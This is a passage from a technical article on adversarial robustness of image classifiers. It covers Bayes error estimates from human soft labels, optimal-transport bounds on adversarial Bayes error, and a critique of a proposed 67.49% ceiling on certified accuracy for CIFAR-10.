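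Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, estimated the Bayes error for two classes directly from soft labels. They took the smaller of the two shares for each image, then averaged over images. An image that 40 of 50 people call "animal" contributes 0.2, and a unanimous one contributes 0. The method needs neither a classifier nor the images themselves. Jeong, Cardone and Dytso (2023), in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, extended it to any number of classes by averaging 1 minus the largest share. They also merged the ten classes into two or three broader groups, and applied the method to Fashion-MNIST-H, a similar set of human labels that Ishida and colleagues had collected.

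| Human labels | Estimate, 2 classes | Estimate, 3 classes | Estimate, 10 classes | Best classifier's error on the benchmark's own labels, 10 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.50% | 1.77% | 4.56% | 0.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST-H | 3.48% | 9.32% | 28.25% | 3.09% |

The estimates fall when classes merge, because a disagreement between "cat" and "dog" no longer matters if both count as animals. For Fashion-MNIST, the ten-class estimate of 28.25% is more than five times either end of Zhang and Sun's range, although they also used Ishida and colleagues' method.

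### Classifiers that beat the estimated limit

On both datasets, the best classifier's error rate is far below the ten-class estimate of unavoidable error. In Jeong and colleagues' comparison, the lowest error on CIFAR-10 comes from the Vision Transformer, a network pretrained on large image collections and then adapted to each benchmark.

The gap is too large to be due to chance. A classifier can beat the Bayes error on a finite test set by chance, because the Bayes error is an average over the whole distribution. But even if the Bayes error were 3.1%, the bottom of Zhang and Sun's range, a classifier would be expected to make at least 310 errors on 10,000 test images, with a standard deviation of about 17, whereas the Vision Transformer makes about 50.

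Sampling error in the votes does not explain it either, because it makes the estimate too low on average, and a lower estimate is harder for a classifier to beat. If an image is truly a fifty-fifty case, for example, chance usually puts one label ahead, so the smaller share among 50 votes averages about 44%. In *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) proved that this bias is small when most images are clear. For two-class CIFAR-10, they put it at no more than 0.28 percentage points, compared with 55.7 under an earlier bound. Their calculation assumes a Bayes error of at most 0.05%, the Vision Transformer's error on the original labels. With 0.5%, which is closer to the annotators' disagreement, the same formula allows a bias of almost 1 point.

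Ishida and colleagues first suspected that the Vision Transformer had overfitted to the test set, some of whose images also appear in the training set. They tested the network on a version of the test set without these duplicates, and then on a new test set built to resemble the original. Its error rose slightly on the first and much more on the second, but stayed below the estimated Bayes error. These checks do not rule out overlap with the much larger collections used in pretraining.

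### Two ways of labelling the same images

Ishida and colleagues' explanation is that the same images were labelled by different methods in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10H. CIFAR-10's creators searched the internet for each class name, shrank the pictures to 32 by 32 pixels, and then asked people to remove the mislabelled ones. The label came from the search term, and the annotators only had to check it. The CIFAR-10H annotators had no search term and had to choose among ten classes by looking only at the small image.

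The two procedures give different posterior probabilities for the same pixels, and so different Bayes errors. Suppose 80% of annotators call a kind of image "cat" and 20% call it "dog", while the benchmark's label for such images is always "cat". A classifier that answers "cat" for these images never makes an error on them under the benchmark's labels. The same answer is wrong 20% of the time when compared with the vote of a randomly chosen annotator, and no other answer does better.

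To test this explanation, Ishida and colleagues replaced each test image's fixed label with one drawn at random from its CIFAR-10H votes, and repeated this 20 times. On two-class versions of CIFAR-10, this raised the Vision Transformer's error to about the estimated Bayes error or slightly above it. In a similar test on two-class Fashion-MNIST, an ordinary network had an error of 3.85%, compared with an estimated minimum of 3.48%. The estimates therefore appear to be sound lower limits on the error in predicting a random annotator's label.

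The smaller image size alone does not explain why people disagree so much more than the classifier errs. The Vision Transformer also received only images reduced to 32 by 32 pixels, and it still recovered the benchmark's label about 99.5% of the time. Unless it had effectively memorised test images during pretraining, the small images must contain enough information to determine nearly all the labels. Much of the annotators' disagreement would then reflect the limits of human vision, or of quick judgements, rather than information missing from the image.

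### Correcting the human labels

Ushio and colleagues tried to correct the annotators' soft labels using the benchmark's labels. Their preferred method, isotonic calibration, replaces the share of annotators who chose "animal" for each image with a new probability. The new probabilities minimize the squared error against the benchmark's labels, under the constraint that they never decrease as the share rises. If 70% of annotators choose "animal" for a group of images, but the benchmark labels 99% of that group as animals, the new probability is close to 0.99. They then estimate the Bayes error from these new probabilities.

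They proved that the estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of images grows, provided that the annotators' shares rank the images correctly, even if the shares themselves are far too cautious. Without a condition of this kind, even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong estimate. For example, if two equally common classes never overlap, the Bayes error is zero. A method that gives every image a probability of 0.5 is still perfectly calibrated, because half the images are positive, but it gives an estimated Bayes error of 50%.

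On CIFAR-10, calibration removed most of the overestimate. Ushio and colleagues also compared calibration methods without knowing the true Bayes error. They replaced a known share of the benchmark labels with random ones and checked whether each estimate rose by the right amount. Isotonic calibration was among the best methods on most datasets. The theory and experiments cover only two classes, so they do not give a corrected estimate for the usual ten-class version of CIFAR-10.

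No classifier can have a lower expected error than the Bayes error, so the Vision Transformer's result implies that the Bayes error for the benchmark's own labels is at most about 0.5%, apart from sampling error and any overlap with the pretraining data. Zhang and Sun's range of 3.1% to 5.2% must come from disagreement among annotators, because the direct method gives zero when each image has a single label. But benchmarks for standard, attack and certified accuracy all count errors against the fixed labels.

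## The lowest error any classifier can reach under attack

The Bayes error limits how well any classifier can do on unaltered inputs. The corresponding limit under attack is the adversarial Bayes error, the lowest robust error that any classifier can reach on a given distribution at a given radius:

adversarial Bayes error = min over f of E [ max over ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ]

The adversarial Bayes error is the minimum error under attack over all functions from inputs to labels, so, like the Bayes error, it is a lower bound for any classifier. At ε = 0 the adversary cannot change anything, so the two are equal.

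Pydi and Jog (2019) show in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* that the lowest error any classifier can reach under attack, called the adversarial Bayes error, is never lower than the Bayes error. Any classifier's robust error is at least its standard error, which is at least the Bayes error. The adversarial Bayes error also never falls as the attack radius grows, because shrinking the radius never raises any classifier's robust error.

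The adversarial Bayes error also has an upper limit. An adversary cannot change the output of a classifier that gives every input the same label. If there are two equally common classes, this classifier is wrong half the time, so the adversarial Bayes error lies between the Bayes error and 50%.

The lowest error any classifier can reach under attack is harder to calculate exactly than the Bayes error. A Bayes classifier can treat each input separately and choose the label with the highest posterior probability there. Under attack, the label a classifier assigns to a point affects every input within ε, because the adversary could move any of those inputs there. The best label for a point therefore depends on how the classes are arranged around it.

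### A formula for two classes

Suppose a negative input and a positive input are at most 2ε apart. Their midpoint is within ε of both, so the adversary can move either one there. The classifier gives the midpoint a single label, which is wrong for one of the two inputs. Any classifier therefore makes at least one error under attack on every such pair.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this observation into an exact formula for two equally common classes, and Pydi and Jog later gave a simpler proof. Imagine pairing every negative input with a positive one. There are many ways to do this, and some leave fewer distant pairs than others. Let D be the smallest possible probability that a pair is more than 2ε apart. Then

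adversarial Bayes error = ½ (1 − D)

In one example, eight inputs are equally likely and the radius is 0.1. The negative inputs are at −0.9, −0.5, −0.15 and −0.05, and the positive ones are at 0.03, 0.13, 0.6 and 0.8. Pairing −0.15 with 0.03 and −0.05 with 0.13 gives two pairs within 0.2, since both are 0.18 apart. Pairing the two closest inputs, −0.05 and 0.03, would give only one. The other four inputs are too far from the opposite class to form close pairs, so two of the four pairs are distant, D is 0.5, and the adversarial Bayes error is 25%, or two errors in eight.

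A threshold at 0 achieves this. The adversary can push −0.05 and 0.03 across the threshold, but cannot push any other input across it.

The best pairing and the best classifier always agree in this way. For finitely many inputs, as Bhagoji and colleagues note, the formula is essentially the König–Egerváry theorem from graph theory. If a line joins every two inputs of opposite classes that are at most 2ε apart, the largest number of lines that share no endpoint equals the smallest number of inputs that together touch every line. In the example, −0.05 and 0.03 touch every line. A classifier that accepts errors on those two inputs can label all the others correctly, because the balls around the remaining inputs of opposite classes do not overlap.

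For continuous distributions, the proof uses optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Here, pairing an input from one distribution with an input from the other costs 1 if they are more than 2ε apart and 0 otherwise, and D is the lowest possible average cost. At ε = 0, only identical inputs can be paired at zero cost, and the formula gives the ordinary Bayes error.

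### Worked cases

Suppose inputs from the negative class are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and inputs from the positive class between 0 and 1. The sign of an input determines its label, so the Bayes error is zero.

With a radius of 0.1, pair each negative input x between −0.2 and 0 with the positive input x + 0.2. These pairs are exactly 0.2 apart and make up 20% of the total. No pairing has more close pairs, because negative inputs below −0.2 are more than 0.2 from every positive input. D is therefore 0.8, and the adversarial Bayes error is 10%. A threshold at 0 reaches it, since the adversary succeeds only on inputs within 0.1 of the threshold, which are 10% of each class. (Pydi and Jog's theorem for uniform classes omits the factor of ½ and would give 20%, but their proof leads to 10%.)

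The average distance between paired inputs would be a poor substitute for D. In this example it is 1 for every pairing, while the share of close pairs can range from 0 to 20%. Pydi and Jog derive a simpler lower bound, ½(1 − W/2ε), from the smallest possible average distance W. Here the bound equals −2, which is uninformative because an error rate can't be negative.

Suppose instead that the classes are separated, with negative inputs between −1 and −0.2 and positive ones between 0.2 and 1. The gap of 0.4 is wider than 2ε, so no pair is close, D is 1, and the adversarial Bayes error is zero. A threshold at 0 labels every input correctly even under attack. The error stays at zero until the radius exceeds 0.2, half the gap, and reaches 12.5% at a radius of 0.3.

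The third case is the pair of normal distributions used earlier to illustrate the Bayes error, with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1. With a radius of 0.5, one attack moves every input from the negative class up by 0.5 and every input from the positive class down by 0.5. The attacked inputs then follow two normal distributions with means −0.5 and +0.5, whose Bayes error is Φ(−0.5), or 30.85%. No classifier can do better against this attack, so the adversarial Bayes error is at least 30.85%.

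The threshold at 0 has exactly this robust error. The adversary can push a positive input below 0 only if the input starts below 0.5, half a standard deviation under its mean, and the probability of this is Φ(−0.5). The same holds for negative inputs by symmetry. For any radius below 1,

adversarial Bayes error = Φ(−(1 − ε))

A radius of 0.1 raises the minimum error from 15.87% to 18.41%, and at a radius of 1 it reaches 50%.

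The table also includes the two squares from Suggala and colleagues' test, where 70% of the labels are positive in one square and 30% in the other.

| Two equally common classes | Radius | Bayes error | Adversarial Bayes error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, touching at 0 | 0.1 | 0% | 10% |
| Uniform, separated by a gap of 0.4 | 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
| Normal, means −1 and +1 | 0.5 | 15.87% | 30.85% |
| Two squares, separated by a gap of 2 | 1 (ℓ∞) | 30% | 30% |

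### Uncertain labels and close neighbours

An input can add to the adversarial Bayes error because its own label is uncertain, or because inputs with a different label lie within 2ε of it. The error comes only from nearby inputs in the touching uniform classes, only from uncertain labels in the squares, and from both in the normal distributions. A perfectly robust classifier may therefore not exist even when every label is certain. When labels are uncertain, an attack does not always raise the minimum error.

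When every label is certain, the adversarial Bayes error can be positive under the original-label convention but is zero under the true-label convention. In the touching uniform case, the adversary defeats the threshold at 0 only through changes that alter the true label. Liu (2026) calls these changes relevant perturbations in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*.

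In *A Fundamental Accuracy–Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, Bahmani (2024) shows that the sum of any classifier's standard and robust errors is at least the larger of two probabilities. The first is the probability that two labels drawn independently for the same input differ, and the second is the probability that an input lies within ε of the classifier's decision boundary.

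This bound is exact for the touching uniform classes with a threshold at 0. The labels never differ, 10% of inputs lie within 0.1 of the boundary, and the two errors are 0% and 10%. The bound is loose for the normal distributions at a radius of 0.5, where the probabilities are about 22% and 24% but the two errors add up to 46.7%. It uses only the larger probability, so it misses much of the error when both are substantial. Its boundary term also depends on the classifier, so the optimal-transport formula is better for finding a limit that applies to every classifier.

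### A higher minimum is not yet a trade-off

With the two normal distributions, the same threshold minimises both standard error and robust error at every radius below 1. A radius of 0.5 almost doubles the lowest possible error, but the most robust classifier loses no standard accuracy. A trade-off exists only if no single classifier minimises both errors.

In this example, there is a tradeoff between standard and robust error once the radius exceeds 1. The adversary can then move the average input of each class past the threshold, which raises the threshold's robust error above 50%. At a radius of 1.5 it is 69%. A classifier that gives every input the same label then has the lowest robust error, 50%, but its standard error is also 50%, compared with 15.87% for the threshold. Pydi and Jog point out that a tiny increase in the radius can therefore completely change which classifier has the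 lowest robust error.

Even without a trade-off, minimising robust error alone can reduce standard accuracy. For the touching uniform classes, every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has a robust error of 10%. Moving the threshold from 0 to 0.1 protects some negative inputs from attack but exposes just as many positive ones. The threshold at 0.1 also mislabels all unaltered positive inputs between 0 and 0.1, which gives it a standard error of 5%. The optimal robust classifier in Pydi and Jog's theorem for uniform classes uses this threshold, because it extends one class's interval by ε. Robust error alone gives no reason to prefer the threshold at 0, which has perfect standard accuracy.

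Bhagoji and colleagues proved that if two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, in any number of dimensions, some linear classifier has the lowest robust error. The same classifier is best at every useful radius if the adversary's norm matches the shape of the data, as with an ℓ2 limit and equal, independent spread in every direction. With an ℓ∞ limit, the adversary can erase any feature whose class means lie within ε of their midpoint, and the best classifier then generally changes with the radius. The best boundary can also move when one class is more common or more spread out than the other.

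### More than two classes

With more than two classes, counting pairs is not always enough to find the minimum error. In *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023) found the exact minimum for any finite set of labelled inputs. Their classifier may choose its answer at random, with probabilities that depend on the input it receives. Let pᵥ be the probability of input v, and qᵥ the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack.

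A group of inputs from different classes is in conflict if the balls around them all share at least one point. The adversary can move any of these inputs to the shared point, where the classifier's label probabilities add up to 1. The values of qᵥ in the group therefore cannot add up to more than 1. Dai and colleagues proved that there are no other restrictions, apart from qᵥ being at least zero. The adversarial Bayes error is then the solution of a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem:

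adversarial Bayes error = 1 − max Σ pᵥ qᵥ, subject to Σ qᵥ ≤ 1 over every group in conflict

Take three equally likely inputs, each from a different class. If all three balls share a point, the three values of qᵥ add up to at most 1, so the classifier is right at most a third of the time and the minimum error is 2/3. If each two balls overlap but no point lies in all three, every qᵥ can be ½. The classifier picks at random between the two possible labels wherever two balls overlap, and the minimum error is only ½. (Dai and colleagues label the corresponding accuracies, 1/3 and ½, as losses.)

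In the case without a common point, a deterministic classifier, which always gives the same answer at the same point, can get only one of the three inputs right, so its error is at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can do better. With two classes, randomness doesn't help, because some deterministic classifier always achieves the minimum error.

How the balls can overlap also depends on the norm. In the plane, if three inputs sit at the corners of an equilateral triangle with sides of 1.9ε, every two of their ℓ2 balls of radius ε overlap, but no point lies in all three. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the balls are boxes with parallel sides, and such boxes always share a point if every two of them overlap.

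The number of possible groups grows so quickly with the number of classes that the full linear program is often impractical. Dai and colleagues therefore ignored groups above a certain size. This removes constraints from the program, which cannot lower the best accuracy, so the result is still a lower bound on the error. For ten-class CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 3, six times the usual radius, adding 3 million conflicts among three images and 10 million among four did not change the bound obtained from pairs.

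A method that needs less computation finds the minimum error for each pair of classes separately and then combines the results. It gave a much weaker bound because it corresponds to an adversary who must choose the competing class before seeing the image.

### The worst distribution an adversary can create

García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, restate an optimal-transport result that holds for any number of classes and for continuous distributions. In terms of Bayes error, it says that

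adversarial Bayes error = highest Bayes error the adversary can create by moving each input by at most ε

One example is the attack on the normal distributions, which moved the two classes towards each other by 0.5. For the touching uniform classes, the worst attack moves negative inputs between −0.2 and 0 up by 0.1, and positive inputs between 0 and 0.2 down by 0.1. Both groups then cover the same interval, where the two labels are equally likely. The attack moves 20% of all inputs, and even the best classifier mislabels half of them.

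A single attack, chosen from the data distribution alone, can therefore force every classifier to make at least the minimum error, so the adversary does not need to know the classifier in advance. For this reason, *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) suggests ordinary training on adversarially augmented data as an alternative to adversarial training on normal data. The worst attack is hard to find because it depends on the data distribution, which nobody fully knows. Any other permitted attack gives only a lower bound on the adversarial Bayes error. Zhang and Sun's ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy is based on one particular change to the distribution, a convolution that spreads each input over the ball around it.

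The main new result of García Trillos and García Trillos extends these limits from the 0-1 loss to other losses, including the cross-entropy loss used to train most networks. In the example of the touching uniform classes, if an attack can move a negative and a positive input to the same point, a classifier does best there by giving each label a probability of ½, which results in a cross-entropy loss of log 2, or about 0.693. This affects 20% of inputs, so the lowest possible average loss is 0.139. Cross-entropy is never smaller than the probability of error, so the older formula already implied a lower bound of 0.10, but the new formula gives the exact minimum. Researchers can therefore compare a network's robust training loss directly with the lowest value any classifier could reach.

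### Estimating the minimum from a sample

In practice, researchers have a sample of inputs rather than the full distribution. For two classes, Bhagoji and colleagues take equally many inputs from each, measure the distance between every input in one class and every input in the other, and use a standard matching algorithm to find the pairing with the fewest distant pairs. This gives the exact adversarial Bayes error for the sample, but on average it underestimates the error for the full distribution, because a classifier can adapt to the particular inputs in a sample, including accidental gaps between them.

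The estimate can be far from the true minimum. Suppose we draw one negative and one positive input from the touching uniform classes, again with a radius of 0.1. The two are within 0.2 of each other only 2% of the time, so the estimate averages 1%, although the true value is 10%. Photographs from different classes are rarely close together, so for them an estimate of zero is weak evidence that the true minimum is zero.

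Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, studied how such estimates behave as the sample grows. They allow any number of classes and unequal class sizes. With two classes of unequal size, part of the larger class is left unpaired. One theorem shows that the estimate is approximately normally distributed around its own average, which describes the random variation between samples but not the tendency to be too low. A second theorem compares a smoothed version of the estimate with the corresponding value for the full distribution. They also bound the number of samples needed. Their results assume that the adversary's cost function varies regularly with the distance moved. This excludes the usual adversary, who can move an input freely up to ε and no further.

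## A proposed ceiling on certified accuracy derived from Bayes error

Zhang and Sun tried to explain why certified accuracy has improved so slowly. By their count, the best figure on CIFAR-10 rose only from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They suggested that label uncertainty may be the obstacle, and calculated that no classifier could exceed 67.49% at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The formula that produced 67.49% does not give an upper limit, although one part of their argument does give a valid but much weaker one.

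### Robust training as fitting a blurred distribution

Zhang and Sun describe robust training as giving each input's label to every point in the ball of radius ε around it. Where the balls around differently labelled inputs overlap, a point receives several labels. Applying this to every input produces a new distribution, the convolution of the original one with the ball. An example drawn from it is an input from the original distribution, moved to a random point in the ball around it, with its label unchanged.

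Their first theorem states that training for certified robustness fits a classifier to this convolved distribution and not to the original one. The proof starts from a formula for robust accuracy:

robust accuracy = E [ ⌊ share of the ball around x that f labels y ⌋ ]

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ round down to a whole number, so an input counts only if the share is exactly 1. Without the rounding, the formula would equal accuracy on the convolved distribution, and the theorem would follow. The proof treats the formula as a convolution without accounting for the rounding, which is the only difference between a worst-case guarantee and an average.

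Suppose a classifier labels inputs above 0 as positive, the radius is 0.5, and a positive input lies at 0.4. The ball around it runs from −0.1 to 0.9, and the classifier labels 90% of it correctly. The average therefore scores this input 0.9, while robust accuracy scores it 0 because the adversary needs only one misclassified point.

The second theorem states that the convolved distribution has at least as high a Bayes error as the original. Its proof is correct. At each point, the Bayes classifier is right in proportion to the density of the most likely class. Convolution replaces each class's density with its average over the ball, and the largest of these averages cannot exceed the average of the largest density at each point in the ball.

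Zhang and Sun illustrated the increase on two synthetic datasets, each with two classes and two-dimensional inputs, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.15. In Moons, the classes are interlocking half-circles blurred by normal noise, and their densities have an exact formula. Convolution raised the Bayes error from 8.54% to 9.24%. In Chan, the densities vary more sharply, and convolution raised the Bayes error from 5.39% to 9.66%. It also changed which class is more likely in the centre of Chan, so the best classifier for the convolved data would mislabel many unaltered inputs there. This is one way that fitting the convolved distribution could lower standard accuracy.

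### A random perturbation and the worst one

The two normal classes from earlier sections, with means −1 and +1 and standard deviation 1, show how much the missing rounding matters. At a radius of 0.5, convolution adds to each input a random shift u, spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5. By symmetry, the best threshold is still 0. A positive input with shift u ends up below 0 with probability Φ(−1 − u), so

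convolved Bayes error = ∫ Φ(−1 − u) du, for u from −0.5 to 0.5

The integral of Φ(t) is G(t) = t · Φ(t) + φ(t), where φ is the standard normal density. The error is therefore G(−0.5) − G(−1.5) = 0.1978 − 0.0293, or 16.85%.

Random shifts thus raise the Bayes error of 15.87% by only about 1 point, while an adversary who chooses the shift raises the minimum error to 30.85%. Random shifts have a smaller effect because half of them move an input away from the threshold, which an adversary would never do.

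The difference between the effects of adversarial and random changes grows with the number of input values. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size m, an adversary's small changes add up to 3,072 · ε · m. Random changes mostly cancel, so the standard deviation of their total effect is only 32 · ε · m, or 96 times smaller.

### Requiring every label to be certain

Zhang and Sun derived stronger limits by adding a condition to the definition of robustness. The classifier must still give the original label throughout the ball, but its output must also match every label that has positive probability at any point there. If an image is a cat with probability 0.99 and a dog with probability 0.01, no classifier can match both labels, so the image counts as a full error. Their third theorem therefore states that, under this strict definition, the error of any classifier is at least the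 probability that an input has an uncertain label.

A corollary needs only the Bayes error. With K classes, the likeliest label always has a probability of at least 1/K, so an uncertain input adds at most (K − 1)/K of its own probability to the Bayes error. Therefore

strict error ≥ K/(K − 1) · Bayes error

The factor is 2 for two classes and 10/9 for ten. A further corollary adds inputs whose labels are certain but that lie within ε of one whose label is uncertain. It estimates their probability from the distribution's lowest density, so it adds nothing when the density falls towards zero, as in a normal distribution.

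None of these limits applies to robust accuracy as benchmarks measure it. For any two normally distributed classes, both labels have positive probability at every point, so the strict error is 100% whatever the means and the radius. This holds even at radius 0, where the adversary can do nothing and robust error should equal the standard error of 15.87%. The corollary also fails under the usual definition of robust error. It gives 2 × 15.87%, or 31.73%, but the threshold at 0 has a robust error of only 30.85% at a radius of 0.5.

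The strict definition caused a similar problem in Zhang and Sun's experiments, where they estimated strict accuracy by comparing a classifier's answers with the labels of sampled neighbours. On Moons, a network with 84.24% certified accuracy had a strict accuracy of practically zero once the sample was large. They explain in their appendix that if the best answer at a point matches a random label with probability a, it matches all n independent labels with probability aⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows unless a is exactly 1. Zhang and Sun took the result as a sign that the field may need to rethink its robustness requirement.

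### The formula behind 67.49%

Zhang and Sun recognised that published certified accuracies do not use the strict condition and could exceed the strict limits. For comparison with those results they used another formula, which we can call the margin formula. It takes the Bayes classifier for the convolved distribution and counts every point within ε of that classifier's boundary as an error. At all other points, it counts the ordinary probability of a wrong label:

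margin error = P(x within ε of the boundary) + E [ 1{x elsewhere} · (1 − maxₖ q(k|x)) ]

Both terms refer to inputs from the convolved distribution, and q(k|x) is the posterior probability under it. The proposed ceiling is 1 minus the margin error. Zhang and Sun compared this ceiling with networks they trained with a recent certified training method, which computes interval bounds on only a small part of each ball.

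| Dataset | Input values | ℓ∞ radius | Proposed ceiling | Certified accuracy reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moons | 2 | 0.15 | 85.72% | 84.24% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | about 75% | 73.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 2/255 | 67.49% | 60.12% |

No network exceeded its ceiling, and the ceilings fell as the radius grew. On Moons, ordinary training gave 91.23% standard accuracy and about 80% certified accuracy. Certified training lowered standard accuracy to 89.66% and raised certified accuracy to within 1.5 points of the ceiling. The paper gives a certified accuracy of 32.35% for Chan. A classifier that always predicts the same class would reach 50% on two equally common classes, so this figure may be an error rate.

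### Why the formula does not give a ceiling

For the two normal classes at a radius of 0.5, the boundary is at 0 and the margin runs from −0.5 to 0.5. By symmetry, it is enough to follow the positive inputs. After the random shift, a positive input lies below a point c with probability G(c − 0.5) − G(c − 1.5). With G(0) = 0.3989, G(−1) = 0.0833 and G(−2) = 0.0085, this gives

- P(below 0.5) = 0.3989 − 0.0833 = 31.56%
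- P(below −0.5) = 0.0833 − 0.0085 = 7.48%

The margin therefore contains 24.08% of the shifted inputs, and another 7.48% lie beyond it on the wrong side. The margin error is their sum, 31.56%, so the proposed ceiling is 68.44%. But the simple threshold at 0 has a robust accuracy of 69.15%, which exceeds a ceiling that is supposed to hold for all classifiers.

The formula is wrong because it accounts for the perturbation twice. It shifts the inputs at random by up to ε, then excludes a margin of width ε around the boundary. With the original distribution in place of the convolved one, the formula would give the true minimum of Φ(−0.5), or 30.85%, which is the probability that an unshifted positive input lies below 0.5.

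Double counting can create an error where none is necessary. The earlier uniform classes are separated by a gap of 0.4, so a threshold at 0 has perfect robust accuracy at a radius of 0.19. Random shifts spread the positive inputs, which start at 0.2, down to 0.01. The formula then counts those below 0.18 as errors because they are within 0.19 of shifted negative inputs. The formula gives a margin error of 4.75%.

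| Two equally common classes | Radius | True minimum | Convolved Bayes error | Margin error | Strict error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, means −1 and +1 | 0.5 | 30.85% | 16.85% | 31.56% | 100% |
| Uniform, touching at 0 | 0.1 | 10% | 2.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Uniform, separated by a gap of 0.4 | 0.19 | 0% | 0% | 4.75% | 0% |

The margin error is never below the true minimum in these examples, and it cannot be in general. It is the robust error of one particular classifier, the Bayes classifier for the convolved distribution, when the adversary attacks inputs that have already been shifted at random. Shifting every input by u has the same effect as moving the classifier's boundary by −u. The margin error is therefore an average of robust errors on the original data over shifted copies of the same classifier, and at least one copy must do as well as that average.

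Some classifier therefore has a robust accuracy of at least 1 minus the margin error. If the densities behind Zhang and Sun's figure are right, the best classifier reaches at least that figure and may do much better. For the normal classes, the moved copies are thresholds between −0.5 and 0.5. Their average robust accuracy is 68.44%, and the threshold at 0 reaches 69.15%.

This also explains why the formula looked right in the experiments. It gives the accuracy of a reasonably good classifier, so a trained network that is slightly worse scores just below it. On Moons, where the densities are exact, the result means that a classifier with at least 85.72% robust accuracy exists and certified training fell at least 1.5 points short of the best possible.

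### Estimating densities in 3,072 dimensions

The figure for CIFAR-10 has a separate weakness, because nobody knows the class densities of photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated them by kernel density estimation, which places a small bump, usually a normal density, on each sample image of a class and averages the bumps. The bumps' width, called the bandwidth, largely determines the result. Narrow bumps on different images hardly overlap, so the estimated classes are almost perfectly separate, while wide bumps overlap so much that the classes become hard to tell apart.

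The paper does not state the bandwidth. Random shifts of up to 2/255 have a standard deviation of 0.0045 on the 0–1 scale, so any normal bump wider than that blurs the images more than the perturbation does. Scott's rule, a common default, sets the bandwidth to the spread of the data times n^(−1/(d+4)), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, which gives a factor of 0.997, so under this rule each bump would be about as wide as the whole class.

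More images would hardly help. For a smooth density in d dimensions, the mean squared error of a well-tuned kernel estimate from n samples falls in proportion to n^(−4/(d+4)). Halving the error takes about 2.8 times as many samples in two dimensions, as in Chan, but 2⁷⁶⁹ times as many in 3,072 dimensions.

The margin formula also requires a sum over all possible images. The tools that Zhang and Sun list, double integration and convolution on a grid, suit two-dimensional data. For CIFAR-10, a grid with only two positions per colour value would have 2³⁰⁷² cells, and Zhang and Sun do not explain how they avoided such a large sum.

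Zhang and Sun also note that the margin error on the two image datasets is at least six times the Bayes error, and attribute the increase to robustness. But their Bayes errors come from human votes, while the class densities appear to come from the benchmarks' own labels. The two kinds of label give very different Bayes errors even without an adversary, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of robustness.

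### Certificates above 67.49%

A single classifier with higher robust accuracy would refute the ceiling. Results under attack suggest that such classifiers exist. The most robust CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has an attack accuracy of 73.71% at a radius of 8/255, four times the radius of the ceiling. But attacks overestimate robust accuracy, so a proof would be better evidence. The best certified training results mentioned earlier, 64.43% and 65.08%, are below the ceiling, but a technique called randomized smoothing has produced higher ones.

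Randomized smoothing turns any network f into a new classifier g. To label an input x, it adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of x, applies f to each copy, and returns the most common answer. Let p₁ be the probability of the most common answer and p₂ that of the runner-up. The answer of g then stays the same for every change to x with an ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

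where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The guarantee works because moving x by a distance r moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. If r is small compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the share of copies with a given label cannot change much. In the worst case, Φ⁻¹(p₁) falls by r/σ and Φ⁻¹(p₂) rises by the same amount, and the two meet when r equals R. For example, if σ is 0.25 and f labels 96% of the noisy copies "truck" and 4% "car", the certified radius is 0.44.

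An ℓ2 guarantee of this size also covers the ℓ∞ radius of 2/255. The longest change within that ℓ∞ radius moves all 3,072 values by 2/255, so its Euclidean length is (2/255) · √3072, just under 0.435.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used this conversion in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. They improved smoothing by attacking g during training. The attack changes an image to lower the average probability of the correct label over several noisy copies, and the network f then trains on noisy versions of the attacked image. Their best model at ℓ∞ radius 2/255 has 86.2% standard accuracy and 68.2% certified accuracy on the full CIFAR-10 test set.

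That is 0.7 points above the proposed ceiling, a small margin. Salman and colleagues estimated the probabilities by sampling, so each certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. On average, this could account for up to 10 of the 10,000 test images, or 0.1 points. The limited number of test images adds more uncertainty, giving the certified accuracy a standard error of about 0.5 points.

In *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024) certified a higher share of images at a larger radius. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from images, and it can use a class label to guide the removal. To classify an image, their method adds noise, removes it once for each class, and measures how closely each result matches the original. It uses these measurements to approximate p(x|k), the density of image x within class k, and then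 calculates the class probabilities with Bayes' theorem.

Chen and colleagues proved that the outputs of such a classifier can change only gradually, but this guarantee alone cannot certify a radius beyond 0.39. They therefore extended the method to noisy images and combined it with randomized smoothing. On CIFAR-10, the combined method has 91.2% standard accuracy, and certified accuracies of 82.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25 and 70.7% at 0.5. Linear interpolation between the last two figures would give about 74% at 0.435, the radius needed for the comparison.

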